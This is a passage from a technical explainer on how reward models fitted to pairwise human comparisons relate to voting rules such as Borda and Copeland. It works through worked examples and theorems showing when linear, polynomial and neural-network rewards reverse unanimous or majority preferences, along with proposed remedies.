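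*Squaring the Circle and Cubing the Sphere* (Perlman and Wellner, 2011) shows that this kind of exact result is impossible in more than three dimensions. The paper is about probability distributions, not voting. It looks for distributions inside the unit ball that look the same from every direction and have each coordinate spread evenly between −1 and 1. In three dimensions, the only one is the even spread over the surface of the sphere. In two, the only one comes from flattening that sphere onto a disc, which makes the candidates denser towards the rim. In four or more, there is none. A coordinate spread evenly between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3. But the squares of all d coordinates add up to at most 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so that average is at most 1/d. This means 1/3 is at most 1/d, so d is at most 3.

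When candidates are spread evenly over a sphere in thousands of dimensions, each voter's utilities are close to normally distributed. The percentile curve is then S-shaped but fairly close to a straight line, with a correlation of √(3/π), or about 0.98, between a utility and its percentile. For one voter, the curvature is a small correction. It matters most when voters' vectors nearly cancel, because the straight parts of their percentile curves then nearly cancel too, and the curved parts can decide the order.

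## What does a linear reward fitted to comparisons compute instead?

Fitting a linear reward to comparisons produces a linear approximation to the Borda scores. The resulting ranking can differ from the Borda ranking even when some other linear reward would match it. It can also reverse a preference that every voter shares, which the Borda count never does.

### Matching Borda scores in weighted sums

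Suppose again that annotators compare every pair of candidates equally often. Write B(a) for a's average number of Borda points per voter, which is the sum of p(a, b) over all opponents b. Any reward r predicts a score of its own,

B̂(a) = the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over b.

The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to r(a) is B̂(a) − B(a). In the unrestricted fit, all these derivatives are zero at the minimum.

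A linear reward has only the d weights to adjust. Raising the weight θ_j by a small amount raises each r(a) in proportion to x_aj, the value of a's j-th feature, so by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to θ_j is the sum of (B̂(a) − B(a)) × x_aj over all candidates. Setting this to zero for every feature gives

the sum of (B(a) − B̂(a)) × x_a over all candidates a = 0.

This is the moment condition, a set of d equations, one for each feature. Each equation requires the observed and predicted Borda scores to have the same sum when weighted by that feature, but the scores of individual responses don't have to match. For example, if a feature is 1 for responses that contain a bulleted list and 0 for the rest, the predicted average Borda score of the responses with lists equals the observed average, though the fit may overrate some of them and underrate others.

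The errors B(a) − B̂(a) also add up to zero, because the two win rates in each pair add up to one, whether observed or predicted. This brings the total to at most d + 1 conditions on m errors. With d + 1 candidates in general position, the conditions force every error to be zero, so the fit reproduces all the Borda scores. With a thousand candidates and ten features, there are at most eleven conditions on a thousand errors, which leaves the individual errors almost unconstrained.

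In practice the sums run over all prompts at once. So if one feature is length, a reward that scores long answers to coding questions too low can still satisfy the equation for length by scoring long answers to history questions too high.

### A regression on Borda scores

The moment condition has no closed-form solution for the logistic loss, but squared loss leads to a familiar formula. Suppose each comparison contributes (1 − (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))², so that the preferred response should lead by exactly 1. For a pair a and b, the average over voters is

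(r(a) − r(b) − (2p(a, b) − 1))² plus a constant,

where 2p(a, b) − 1 is the majority margin as a share of the voters. The fit is therefore trying to turn margins into differences between rewards.

With free rewards and every pair compared, the least-squares solution is the Borda count, as *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) points out. If the rewards average zero, the solution is r(a) = (2B(a) − (m − 1))/m. For any other rewards, the total loss exceeds this minimum by m times the sum of the squared distances from the solution, after shifting the rewards to average zero. Minimising the loss over linear rewards therefore means choosing α and θ to minimise

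the sum of (B(a) − α − ⟨θ, x_a⟩)² over all candidates a.

This is an ordinary linear regression of Borda scores on features. (The vector from the pairwise fit is 2/m times the regression's θ, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

The logistic fit is close to this regression when the predicted win rates are near 50%, because σ(z) is then approximately 1/2 + z/4. So a linear reward fitted in either way approximates the Borda scores as closely as a linear function of the features can. Neither method optimizes for the order of the scores, and if two candidates have nearly the same features, putting them in the wrong order barely affects the approximation.

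### Six candidates and a unanimous preference

This example follows the design of a proof by Ge and colleagues. The candidates are a, b and c and their near-copies a′, b′ and c′. Two voters have the parameter vector (1, 3) and rank the candidates a > a′ > b > b′ > c′ > c. A third voter has the vector (−1, 0) and ranks them c′ > c > b′ > b > a′ > a. All three voters prefer c′ to c, but the third disagrees with the other two about every other pair.

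The regression gives θ ≈ (0.601, 0.122). The logistic loss gives θ ≈ (0.422, 0.086), which points in almost the same direction. To two decimal places, both fits predict the same scores:

| Candidate | Features | Borda total | Average points | Predicted points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 10 | 3.33 | 3.17 | +0.16 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 9 | 3.00 | 3.11 | −0.11 |
| b | (1, 1) | 8 | 2.67 | 2.57 | +0.10 |
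| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 7 | 2.33 | 2.51 | −0.18 |
| c | (0, 0) | 4 | 1.33 | 1.85 | −0.51 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 7 | 2.33 | 1.79 | +0.54 |

The errors satisfy the moment condition, since they add up to zero, apart from rounding, when multiplied by either feature. The candidates c and c′ have the largest errors, but these have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the sums because the two candidates have almost the same features.

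Both fits rank c above c′, although c′ won every comparison between them. The logistic fit gives c a reward of 0 and c′ a reward of about −0.038, so the predicted probability that c′ beats c is 49%. Ranking c above c′ violates Pareto optimality (PO). It also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because the majority ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c is the ballot of two of the voters and is therefore feasible.

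The same ballot agrees with the Borda ranking, apart from the tie between b′ and c′. A linear reward could have put c′ above c without contradicting the Borda count on any other pair, whereas the rankings of the triangle and the sphere were infeasible. The features also distinguish c from c′, since all six feature vectors are different. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of a reward model into a part due to features that make different responses look identical and a part due to the remaining mismatch between the preferences and the reward. The first part is therefore zero here.

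The reversal does not depend on the distance of 0.1 between originals and copies. Suppose that the copies move towards their originals until they merge. Each pair of distinct positions then occurs four times in the data, and the comparison of a candidate with its own copy adds only a constant to the loss, so the fit is the same as for a, b and c alone. These three are not on a line, so the fit matches their Borda scores exactly:

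σ(r(a) − r(b)) + σ(r(a)) = 4/3 and σ(r(b) − r(a)) + σ(r(b)) = 1, with r(c) = 0.

The second equation requires r(b) to be half of r(a). With t = r(b), the first becomes σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3, which gives t ≈ 0.468 and hence θ ≈ (0.468, 0), so the second feature has no weight. If c′ is at (−ε, ε/2) for small ε, its reward is close to −0.468ε, while c's is 0. The reversal therefore persists however close the copies are to the originals, unless they are identical.

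The size of the majority hardly matters either. If a fraction p of the voters have the vector (1, 3), the condition becomes σ(t) + σ(2t) = 2p, which has a positive solution whenever 1/2 < p < 1. Even a minority of 1% leads to a reversal if the copies are close enough.

### The general theorem

Ge and colleagues prove that this happens with a wide range of loss functions. Let the loss for each comparison be ℓ(z), where z is the reward of the rejected candidate minus that of the preferred one. Their Theorem 3.1 makes two assumptions:

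- ℓ(0) is greater than the lowest value that ℓ takes or approaches.
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

Any linear rank aggregation rule that minimises such a loss fails both Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC). If the loss has no minimum, the theorem applies to rankings produced by parameter vectors whose loss is arbitrarily close to its infimum.

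The logistic loss log(1 + e^z), the exponential loss and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + z) all meet the conditions. The hinge loss is zero once the preferred candidate leads by at least 1. The squared loss (1 + z)² is not monotone, but it is strictly convex. The first assumption excludes losses such as max(0, z), for which θ = 0 is optimal and compatible with every ranking.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. A fraction p of the voters rank a > b > c and the rest rank c > b > a. With the features above, θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a), so θ can produce any rewards for a and b. Ge and colleagues use convexity to show that, for a suitable p, there are numbers A > 0 and A′ such that every optimal θ has θ₁ > A and θ₂ < A′. They then place the copies a′ and b′ a distance ε to the left of their originals, and c′ at (−ε, δε), where 0 < δ < 1 and δA′ < A. The reward of c′ is ε(−θ₁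 + δθ₂). The factor in parentheses is negative at the optimum for merged copies and, by continuity, remains negative when ε is small but not zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the method as planting a pair of candidates that differ only by a vanishing perturbation.

The printed proof contains an error that does not affect the theorem. It gives the majority's parameter vector as (1, 1), and a footnote gives the resulting reward of c′ as (1 − δ)ε. The reward is actually (δ − 1)ε, which is negative, so these voters would rank c above c′ and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. Nasipuri and colleagues also report an incorrect parameter vector in the proof and say that it can be corrected. The vector (1, t) produces the required ranking for any t greater than 1/δ. In the six-candidate example, δ is 1/2, so any t above 2 works, such as (1, 3).

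An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit, like the Borda count, satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) but fails pairwise majority consistency (PMC). Restricting the reward to be linear makes the fit lose PO, the more basic of the two guarantees, and it still fails PMC.

A large group of annotators is almost never unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this, but argue that PO matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each comparison records which response better follows one of them. With only a few principles, one response is often better than another on all of them. The theorem then means that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. The six-candidate example needs only two principles, one with twice the weight of the other.

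### Why disagreement elsewhere matters

Without the third voter in the example, the other two would agree about every pair. The fit could then reduce the loss towards zero with ever larger multiples of (1, 3), all of which rank c′ above c. So including the third voter, who ranks c′ first, causes the fit to rank c′ below c.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain this through the size of the parameter vector θ. When voters disagree about a pair, the data contain comparisons in both directions, and a large difference in reward increases the loss on the comparisons it contradicts. If the disputed pairs differ in enough directions, θ cannot become large in any direction without increasing the loss. Disagreement therefore limits the length of θ, and the fit has to divide that limited length among the comparisons.

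Ranking c′ above c with confidence would greatly increase the loss. Under the vector s × (1, 3), c′ leads c by only 0.05s, so a predicted probability of 95% requires s to be about 59. Candidate a would then lead c by about 294, and the third voter's preference for c over a would add about 294 to the loss. By comparison, the total loss at the fitted vector is 29.39, summed over all 45 comparisons. Even raising c′ level with c would increase that total to 29.49. The fitted vector instead ranks c above c′, which adds only about 0.06 to the loss on their three comparisons, relative to a tie.

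Limiting the length of θ can cause a reversal even when there is only one voter. In one example from a family described by Hollender and Kraiczy, the voter's vector is (0.5, 1) and the candidates are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1), so the voter's ranking is a > c > b. If θ must have length 1, the vector with the lowest logistic loss is about (0.998, 0.055), which ranks b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve a and depend mainly on the first feature, so the fit puts nearly all its weight on that feature. Without the limit, multiples of the voter's vector would get all three comparisons right.

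When all rewards are equal, comparisons between distant candidates have the most influence on θ. The gradient of the logistic loss for one comparison, with respect to θ, is the prediction error times the difference between the two feature vectors. The prediction error is the same for every comparison in this case, so the size of the gradient is proportional to the distance between the candidates. In the six-candidate example, a is 20 times as far from c as c′ is. Two voters prefer a to c and one prefers c to a, so two of their three gradients cancel. The remaining one is still more than six times as large as the three voters' combined gradient for c and c′, on which they all agree. Each voter also makes eight comparisons between the group around a and b and the pair c and c′, but only one between c and c′.

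Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured this effect in language-model reward models. They sorted pairs of responses into groups with nearly the same prediction error and found that within each group, the gradient increased with the distance between the two responses' internal representations. On RewardBench, a set of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the smallest gradients. Two solutions to a programming problem may differ only by one mistake that makes the second useless, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer share little text.

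The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides the weight of each comparison by the distance between the two representations. In tests with two base models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, and two datasets of 80,000 pairs, it improved the reward models throughout, with gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category. The tests measured accuracy and did not count reversals of unanimous preferences. In the six-candidate example, however, the same weighting corrects the ranking: it changes the fitted vector to about (0.19, 0.68), which puts all six candidates in the majority order.

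This repair is fragile because dividing by distance doesn't correct for how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared the disputed pairs a fifth more often than c with c′, c would rank above c′ again.

### Outside the cone of the voters

There is a simple way to guarantee PO in the linear model, if one knows the voters' parameter vectors v₁, …, v_n. Let

θ = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_n v_n,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If every voter prefers c′ to c, then ⟨v_i, x_c′ − x_c⟩ is positive for every voter i. The difference in reward between c′ and c is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its λ, so it is positive too. Adding up the voters' utilities therefore respects every unanimous preference, whatever scale each voter's utility has.

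The vectors of this form make up a cone. With the voters (1, 3) and (−1, 0), the cone covers directions from 72° to 180°, measured anticlockwise from the axis of the first feature. Both fitted vectors point at about 11.5°, well outside it. Whenever θ is outside the cone, there is some direction in feature space that all the voters favour and the reward penalises. This reverses an actual preference only if two candidates differ in such a direction, as c and c′ do.

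The fitted vector leaves the cone because ranks discard the sizes of utility differences. Borda scores are averages over voters and regression is linear in the scores, so the fitted vector is the average of the vectors from regressing each voter's points separately. This average would be inside the cone if each vector were a positive multiple of that voter's own vector. But regressing the points of a voter with the vector (1, 3) gives about (1.97, 0.06). This voter's utility drops from 3.9 for b′ to 0.05 for c′, mostly because of the second feature, but their points drop only from 2 to 1. Converting utilities to ranks has removed nearly all the weight on the second feature. The resulting vector even ranks c above c′, contrary to the voter's ballot. The third voter's points give (−2.15, 0.24), and the average over the three voters is (0.60, 0.12).

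With the logistic loss, a single voter's comparisons would not cause this problem, because θ can grow until it reproduces the whole ballot. When voters disagree, θ stays finite and the logistic fit behaves much like the regression.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fitted vector can leave the cone even when the candidates are placed so that comparisons point in every direction equally often. In their example, the first voter's vector lies along the diagonal (1, 1), and the second's points in almost the opposite direction, rotated slightly so that the cone lies on the anticlockwise side of the diagonal. The first voter has slightly more weight. Comparisons along the vertical axis are slightly longer than those along the horizontal axis, which is enough to turn the fitted vector clockwise, out of the cone. The vertical feature ends up with less weight because, although longer comparisons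 have more influence on θ, a smaller weight is enough to produce the same difference in reward, and the second effect is larger. The fit therefore doesn't always favour the direction with the longest comparisons, but depends on the whole distribution of comparisons, which is unrelated to what the voters want.

### How often does it happen?

Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals in data from an experiment on group deliberation, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions at a time, represented each question and statement by a fixed embedding of 768 numbers, and fitted one linear reward to all the comparisons. The BT fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. When they instead chose a linear reward to avoid reversals, these figures fell to 0.44% and 1.72%, so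 the embedding was responsible for only a small part of the reversals.

The fit may agree with the Borda count in some of the 22.71% of cases, but it cannot in any of the 2.24%. A Bradley-Terry fit with a separate reward for each statement would not have reversed any unanimous preferences, so all of the 2.24% comes from using one parameter vector for all 2,000 statements.

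## Can richer reward models or adapted voting rules solve the problem?

A sufficiently flexible reward model reproduces the Borda order on the responses that annotators compared, but this guarantees nothing about new responses. For any fixed polynomial degree or network width, there is also a set of responses on which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. The alternative is to keep the linear reward and use a voting rule that always returns a ranking that some linear reward can produce. Such a rule can preserve unanimous preferences, but it can't always rank the Borda winner first.

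### Polynomials and neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting a polynomial reward of degree d can violate both PO and PMC, however large d is. The result covers every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, which includes the logistic loss. Two features, x and y, and three voters are enough. Two of the voters care only about getting more x, and the third cares only about getting more y.

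The construction starts with two candidates, c₀ and c₁, both at (0, 0). The voters will disagree about every other pair. The construction then finds the best rewards without any restriction and places the remaining candidates so that the linear function −x − y gives exactly these rewards. For degree 1, two more candidates are enough, at about (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75), with rewards of 0.52 and 0.88. For degree d, the construction adds d(d + 1) candidates, with d + 1 on each of d parallel lines. If a second polynomial of degree d gave the same rewards, its difference from −x − y would be zero at d + 1 points on each line, and therefore on all d lines, as well as at the origin. A polynomial of degree d that is zero in all these places must be zero everywhere. The best fit is therefore −x − y, even though higher powers are allowed.

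If c₀ moves to (δ, δ) for some small δ > 0, all three voters prefer it to c₁ because it has more of both features. The fitted polynomial barely changes, so it still decreases in that direction and ranks c₀ below c₁. The fit penalises both features, although no voter dislikes either, because the other candidates with more x have so much less y that −x − y rises with x.

The theorem shows that for any fixed degree, there is a set of candidates on which polynomial rewards of that degree fail. For any fixed set of candidates, however, a high enough degree works, because a polynomial of degree m − 1 can give m distinct candidates any rewards. In the six-candidate example, where the linear fit ranked c above c′ although everyone preferred c′, a cubic can set each candidate's reward independently, so a cubic fit follows the Borda count and corrects the reversal. But cubics fail on another set of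 14 candidates.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of d ReLU units. Each unit computes a linear function of the features and replaces negative values with zero, and the reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of the units' outputs. With two features, each unit adds a line along which the reward's slope changes. These d lines divide the plane into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions, and the reward is linear within each.

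The proof places enough candidates in each of d strips that at least three in each strip must share a region, which determines the slope there. The network can reproduce the chosen slopes only by using all its creases, which leaves none to treat a nearly identical pair separately. As before, separating the pair therefore reverses a unanimous preference. The construction works for every width from 2 upwards, with a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. It uses 27 candidates for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers with a fixed architecture.

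These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference in practice, because each set of candidates is built to make a particular architecture fail.

### More features

Adding features is another way to make a reward more flexible, but Dong and colleagues argue that it has a drawback. In their example, three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first response beats the second in two thirds of comparisons, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. A reward that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. A reward that uses both features can distinguish all three, but then no scores can fit the cycle.

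They prove a lower bound on the loss from indistinguishable responses and another on the loss from cycles. As features are added, the first bound falls and the second rises. In their experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

If each richer set of features contains the poorer one, as Dong and colleagues assume, extra features can't raise the lowest attainable loss, because a freely chosen function of the richer set can ignore them. The intermediate minimum has to come from something else, such as imperfect fitting. The Borda count can also handle cycles. In the three-response example, each response has an average win rate of 50%, and the BT fit gives all three the same reward.

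### New responses

A reward model that can score each compared response independently ranks those responses by Borda count, by the theorem in Halpern and colleagues. This restores PO on those responses, but the model still fails PMC. Its scores for other responses depend on which of many equally good fits training finds.

The four-candidate example, with O inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, shows how much freedom remains. The Borda scores are 6 for O and 4 for each of the others. Two quadratic functions match them exactly:

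q₁ = 6 − (2/9)(x² − xy + y²)

q₂ = 6 − (2/3)(x + y + xy)

In the BT fit, O leads each of the others by log 2. Multiplying either quadratic by (log 2)/2 gives this lead, so both achieve the lowest possible loss. If the language model then produces a new response at (−3, 0), it scores 4 under q₁, well below O, and 8 under q₂, well above O. If the three voters ranked all five responses, O would still come first, with 7 points against 6 for the new one, so q₂ is wrong, but comparisons among the original four could not have shown this.

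An advantage of linear rewards is that, if the voters' preferences are linear, any θ in the cone of the voters' vectors respects their unanimous preferences, even about responses nobody has seen. But it is difficult to ensure that the fitted θ lies in this cone.

### Evenly spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy found a condition on the data under which a linear reward that minimises the loss satisfies PO over the whole space. The result holds when every voter judges comparisons that all have the same length and point in all directions of feature space equally often, and at least two voters have vectors pointing in different directions. The loss also has to be convex, non-decreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, as the logistic loss is.

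The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which makes each voter's share of the loss depend only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's vector. For a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose θ penalises some direction that every voter favours. Then one can tilt θ towards that direction, keeping its length the same, so that its angle to every voter's vector shrinks. This reduces every voter's loss, so the original θ wasn't optimal.

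The lengths can vary at random, as long as their distribution is the same in every direction and for every voter. The guarantee fails if they vary systematically with direction, as in the earlier example, where vertical comparisons were slightly longer.

PMC still fails under these ideal conditions. For example, with squared loss, the fitted vector is a multiple of the average of the voters' vectors, each scaled to length 1. For the three voters in the six-candidate example, it points in the direction (−0.37, 1.90), which ranks the candidates b′ > b > a′ > a > c′ > c. The candidates c and c′ are no longer reversed, but b now ranks above a, although two of the three voters prefer a.

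Hollender and Kraiczy question whether PMC is desirable here. Suppose a share p of voters have one vector and the rest have another. PMC requires the reward to follow the first group completely when p is just above one half, and the second group completely when p is just below. A developer may prefer a compromise that shifts gradually with p.

Developers can easily make the differences between feature vectors equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. Covering directions evenly is much harder when an embedding has thousands of dimensions. This requires reweighting existing comparisons or collecting more, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons developers would need.

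### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add a separate correction ε_c for each candidate:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c.

Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, so a linear program keeps them small by minimising the sum of their absolute values. The constraints are that each weight in θ is between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale, and that the preferred candidate in each listed preference leads by a margin of at least η.

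The list contains the majority preferences. If these form cycles, Nasipuri and colleagues order the candidates by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that contradicts this order. They never drop a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, fewer candidates beat a than b. The corrected reward therefore satisfies PO and PMC and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The program doesn't assume that voters' preferences are linear. With an odd number of voters, ordering candidates by defeats gives the same ranking as their Copeland scores, so the method follows majorities, not the Borda count. If a developer listed the pairs in Borda order instead, the same program would produce the Borda ranking.

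In the four-candidate example, O beats the other three, which form a cycle. Breaking the ties alphabetically drops the majority for C over A, so the target ranking is O, A, B, C. No linear reward can rank O first, so a correction is needed. The smallest total correction is 2η, all of it added to O. The linear part gives A a reward of η, B and O a reward of 0, and C a reward of −η, so the correction raises O's reward to 2η and ranks it first.

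With θ = 0, corrections alone can produce any ranking of m candidates by setting their rewards η apart. The total size of these corrections is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, so the program never needs a larger total. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct profiles that require at least half this total. In these profiles all voters agree, but the candidates' features are so similar that the linear part can barely separate them.

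Nasipuri and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of the corrections. A new response has no correction, so only θ is useful after training, but the θ with the smallest corrections may be a poor reward on its own. In one of their examples, it gets four of six pairs wrong, while −θ would get only two wrong. They therefore propose a second program, LP3, which adds a penalty to the total correction. For each preference on the list, the penalty is proportional to the amount by which the linear part alone falls short of the margin η. The penalty is a version of the hinge loss, applied to majority labels.

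LP3 produced the linear reward that avoided most reversals in the experiment on group deliberation. Over all the listed preferences, the linear BT fit reversed 17.51% and the linear part of LP3 reversed 1.39%. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92% fewer reversals. Nasipuri and colleagues also repeated the experiment after compressing the embedding to fewer features:

| Features | All reversals, BT | All reversals, LP3 | Unanimous preferences reversed, BT | Unanimous preferences reversed, LP3 |
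|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 200 | 24.40% | 22.12% | 6.70% | 8.44% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

Most of the improvement disappears with fewer features, and in all four compressed versions the BT fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than LP3. This is probably because LP3 counts a 3-to-2 vote as heavily as a 5-to-0 vote, whereas the BT fit gives more weight to larger majorities.

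The comparison also favours LP3 in several ways. LP3 is designed to reproduce majority preferences, which is what the test measures, while BT fits all the individual votes and so tends towards the Borda order. A BT fit to majority labels would be a fairer baseline. Nasipuri and colleagues also restricted the BT weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 iterations. Limiting the size of θ can cause reversals by itself, but the same limit hardly affects LP3, which needs a margin of only 0.00001. They also counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the results don't show which reward is better for new statements.

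### The nearest feasible ranking

If the reward must be linear, one can compute the Borda ranking and then look for a feasible ranking close to it. Regression on Borda scores does this by fitting a linear reward to the scores, but it can reverse unanimous preferences. Another option is to choose the feasible ranking that reverses the fewest pairs of the Borda ranking. Ge and colleagues give an example where this also violates PO.

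The example has 20 candidates, six voters and seven features. The candidates come in seven groups, and all voters agree on the order of the groups. Within the groups, the order depends on these comparisons between weights:

θ₁ > θ₂, θ₂ > θ₃, and so on up to θ₆ > θ₇, and finally θ₇ > θ₁.

Each inequality determines the order of one group. The first group has two candidates, and the other six groups have three each, with the middle candidate's features halfway between those of the other two. All six voters satisfy θ₁ > θ₂, so they all rank candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second. Each voter violates exactly one of the other six inequalities, different for each voter, and so reverses the order of that inequality's group.

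Five of the six voters agree on the order of each group of three, so the Borda ranking puts every group in its usual order. That ranking requires all seven inequalities to hold at once, which is impossible because they form a cycle, so a feasible ranking must reverse at least one group. Reversing the first group changes only one pair, while reversing a group of three changes three. The nearest feasible ranking therefore puts candidate 2 first, although every voter ranks candidate 1 first.

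Ge and colleagues devised the example for linear Kemeny, which chooses the feasible ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual preferences. It makes the same choice, because putting candidate 2 first causes 24 disagreements, 6 about the first group and 18 about the others, while the best ranking with candidate 1 first causes 30. Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC and, like the ordinary Kemeny rule, reinforcement for complete rankings, which Ge and colleagues call separability. But it fails PO because it is restricted to feasible rankings.

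### Filling positions by Borda score

Ge and colleagues describe another way to adapt a voting rule, called leximax. Applied to the Borda count, it gives first place to the candidate with the highest Borda score among those that some linear reward can rank first. Second place goes to the highest-scoring candidate that a linear reward can rank second given that first choice, and the remaining places are filled the same way. If some linear reward can produce the full Borda ranking, leximax Borda returns it.

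This rule can also violate PO. Take the four-candidate example, add a third feature that is 0 for A, B, C and O, and add a candidate D at (0, 0, −1). Give all three voters a weight of 1 on the new feature:

| Voter's vector | Ranking |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 1) | A > O > D > B > C |
| (−2, 3, 1) | B > O > D > C > A |
| (−1, −2, 1) | C > O > D > A > B |

The Borda scores are 9 for O, 6 for D and 5 for each of A, B and C. O can't come first, because it is still the average of A, B and C. D has the next highest score and can come first, for example under θ = (0, 0, −1). Leximax Borda therefore puts D first, although every voter prefers O to D.

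The remedy is to consider only feasible rankings that respect every unanimous preference, as each voter's own ballot does. D then cannot come first. If ties go to the earlier letter, the result is the first voter's ballot, A, O, D, B, C.

With this constraint, leximax Borda satisfies PO by construction. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, meaning that moving the winner up a ballot can't make it lose. Such a move raises the winner's Borda score and lowers only the scores of the candidates it passes, so no candidate can newly outscore it.

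But the constraint applies only when voters are unanimous. Suppose ten voters submit each of the three ballots above. The rule still returns A, O, D, B, C. Three more voters join, two with the ranking A > O > D > B > C and one with A > D > O > B > C. On their own, these three would produce the same result. But one of the 33 voters now prefers D to O, so the constraint no longer applies. D has 67 points and A has 62, so D comes first, although the other 32 voters prefer O to D. This also violates reinforcement, since two electorates that produce the same ranking separately produce a different one together. Leximax Borda without the constraint doesn't have this defect, because the candidates available for each position then depend only on the features.

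An adaptation of the Borda count cannot satisfy PMC if it agrees with the original whenever all rankings are feasible. In the five-voter profile, PMC requires A to come first, but the Borda count puts B first. If the three candidates' features aren't on one line, every ranking is feasible, so the adapted rule must also put B first and violates PMC.

### Why majority directions are not enough

A developer who cares more about PMC could start from a rule that depends only on which candidate in each pair has the majority, not on the size of that majority. One such rule, the Copeland rule, satisfies both PO and PMC in ordinary voting. But Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.7 that every linear rank aggregation rule of this kind violates PO.

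The proof uses their example with nine candidates and four features, where c* beats every other candidate by majority but can't come first. Of the other eight, four lie in the positive direction along an axis and four in the negative direction. Call the positive ones 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each of the five voters ranks one of these first, c* second, then the other three positive candidates, and then the four negative ones. Two possible electorates are:

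| Electorate | How the voters order candidates 1 to 4 | c* against 1 | c* against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 | 5–0 | 4–1 |
| Second | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 | 3–2 | 5–0 |

Every pair of candidates has the same majority winner in both electorates, so a rule that uses only majority directions must return the same ranking for both. That ranking must put some candidate above c*. Putting candidate 1 above c* reverses a unanimous preference in the first electorate, and putting candidate 2 above it does so in the second. Ge and colleagues give similar electorates for candidates 3 and 4, and every voter always prefers c* to the negative candidates. So whichever ranking the rule returns, in some electorate with these majorities every voter prefers c* to a candidate ranked above it.

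The theorem covers leximax Copeland without a PO constraint, and linear rewards fitted to majority labels if ties between equally good fits are broken consistently. Ge and colleagues show that such fits satisfy PMC with any non-decreasing loss for which ignoring the data isn't optimal. The theorem also covers the linear part of LP3, because its list of preferences depends only on majority directions. The linear part must therefore reverse a unanimous preference for some electorates, even though the corrected reward never does.

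The theorem doesn't cover the Borda count, because Borda uses the sizes of the majorities, which differ between the two electorates. A Borda-based linear rule could therefore satisfy PO, but the example with candidate D shows that it isn't guaranteed to.

### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

To satisfy both PO and PMC, Ge and colleagues combine majority directions with a list of the unanimous preferences. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO, works as follows:

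1. Count each candidate's majority wins (its Copeland score).
2. List every pair on which all voters agree.
3. Go through the candidates from the highest Copeland score downwards. For each one, use a linear program to check whether some θ ranks it first and respects every pair on the list. Give first place to the first candidate that passes.
4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

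The rule satisfies PO because it can choose only rankings that agree with the voters on every pair they order unanimously. It satisfies PMC because a majority ranking, if one exists, is also the Copeland ranking, and the rule returns it whenever it is feasible. A candidate that more than half of the voters rank first always wins, since it has the highest Copeland score and those voters' ballots show that it can come first. The rule also satisfies winner monotonicity, for the same reason as the Borda version.

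It fails reinforcement for complete rankings, as the ordinary Copeland rule does. None of the adapted rules has all the properties in this table:

| Rule | PO | PMC | A majority's first choice wins | Reinforcement for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax Borda | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leximax Borda subject to PO | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
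| Leximax Copeland subject to PO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Filling all m positions takes at most m(m + 1)/2 linear programs, or 45 for nine responses to one prompt. But a reward model uses the same θ for all prompts, so the rule has to rank all the responses together. The 95,017 training pairs in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* contain up to 190,034 responses, which could require up to about 18 billion linear programs, each with thousands of unknowns. Nasipuri and colleagues need only one linear program for their corrections, though it is large.

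The rule also depends on every voter's ballot being feasible. If three responses differ only in length and every voter likes the medium one best, no candidate passes the first check, so the rule returns nothing. The corrections of Nasipuri and colleagues would still give an answer in this case.

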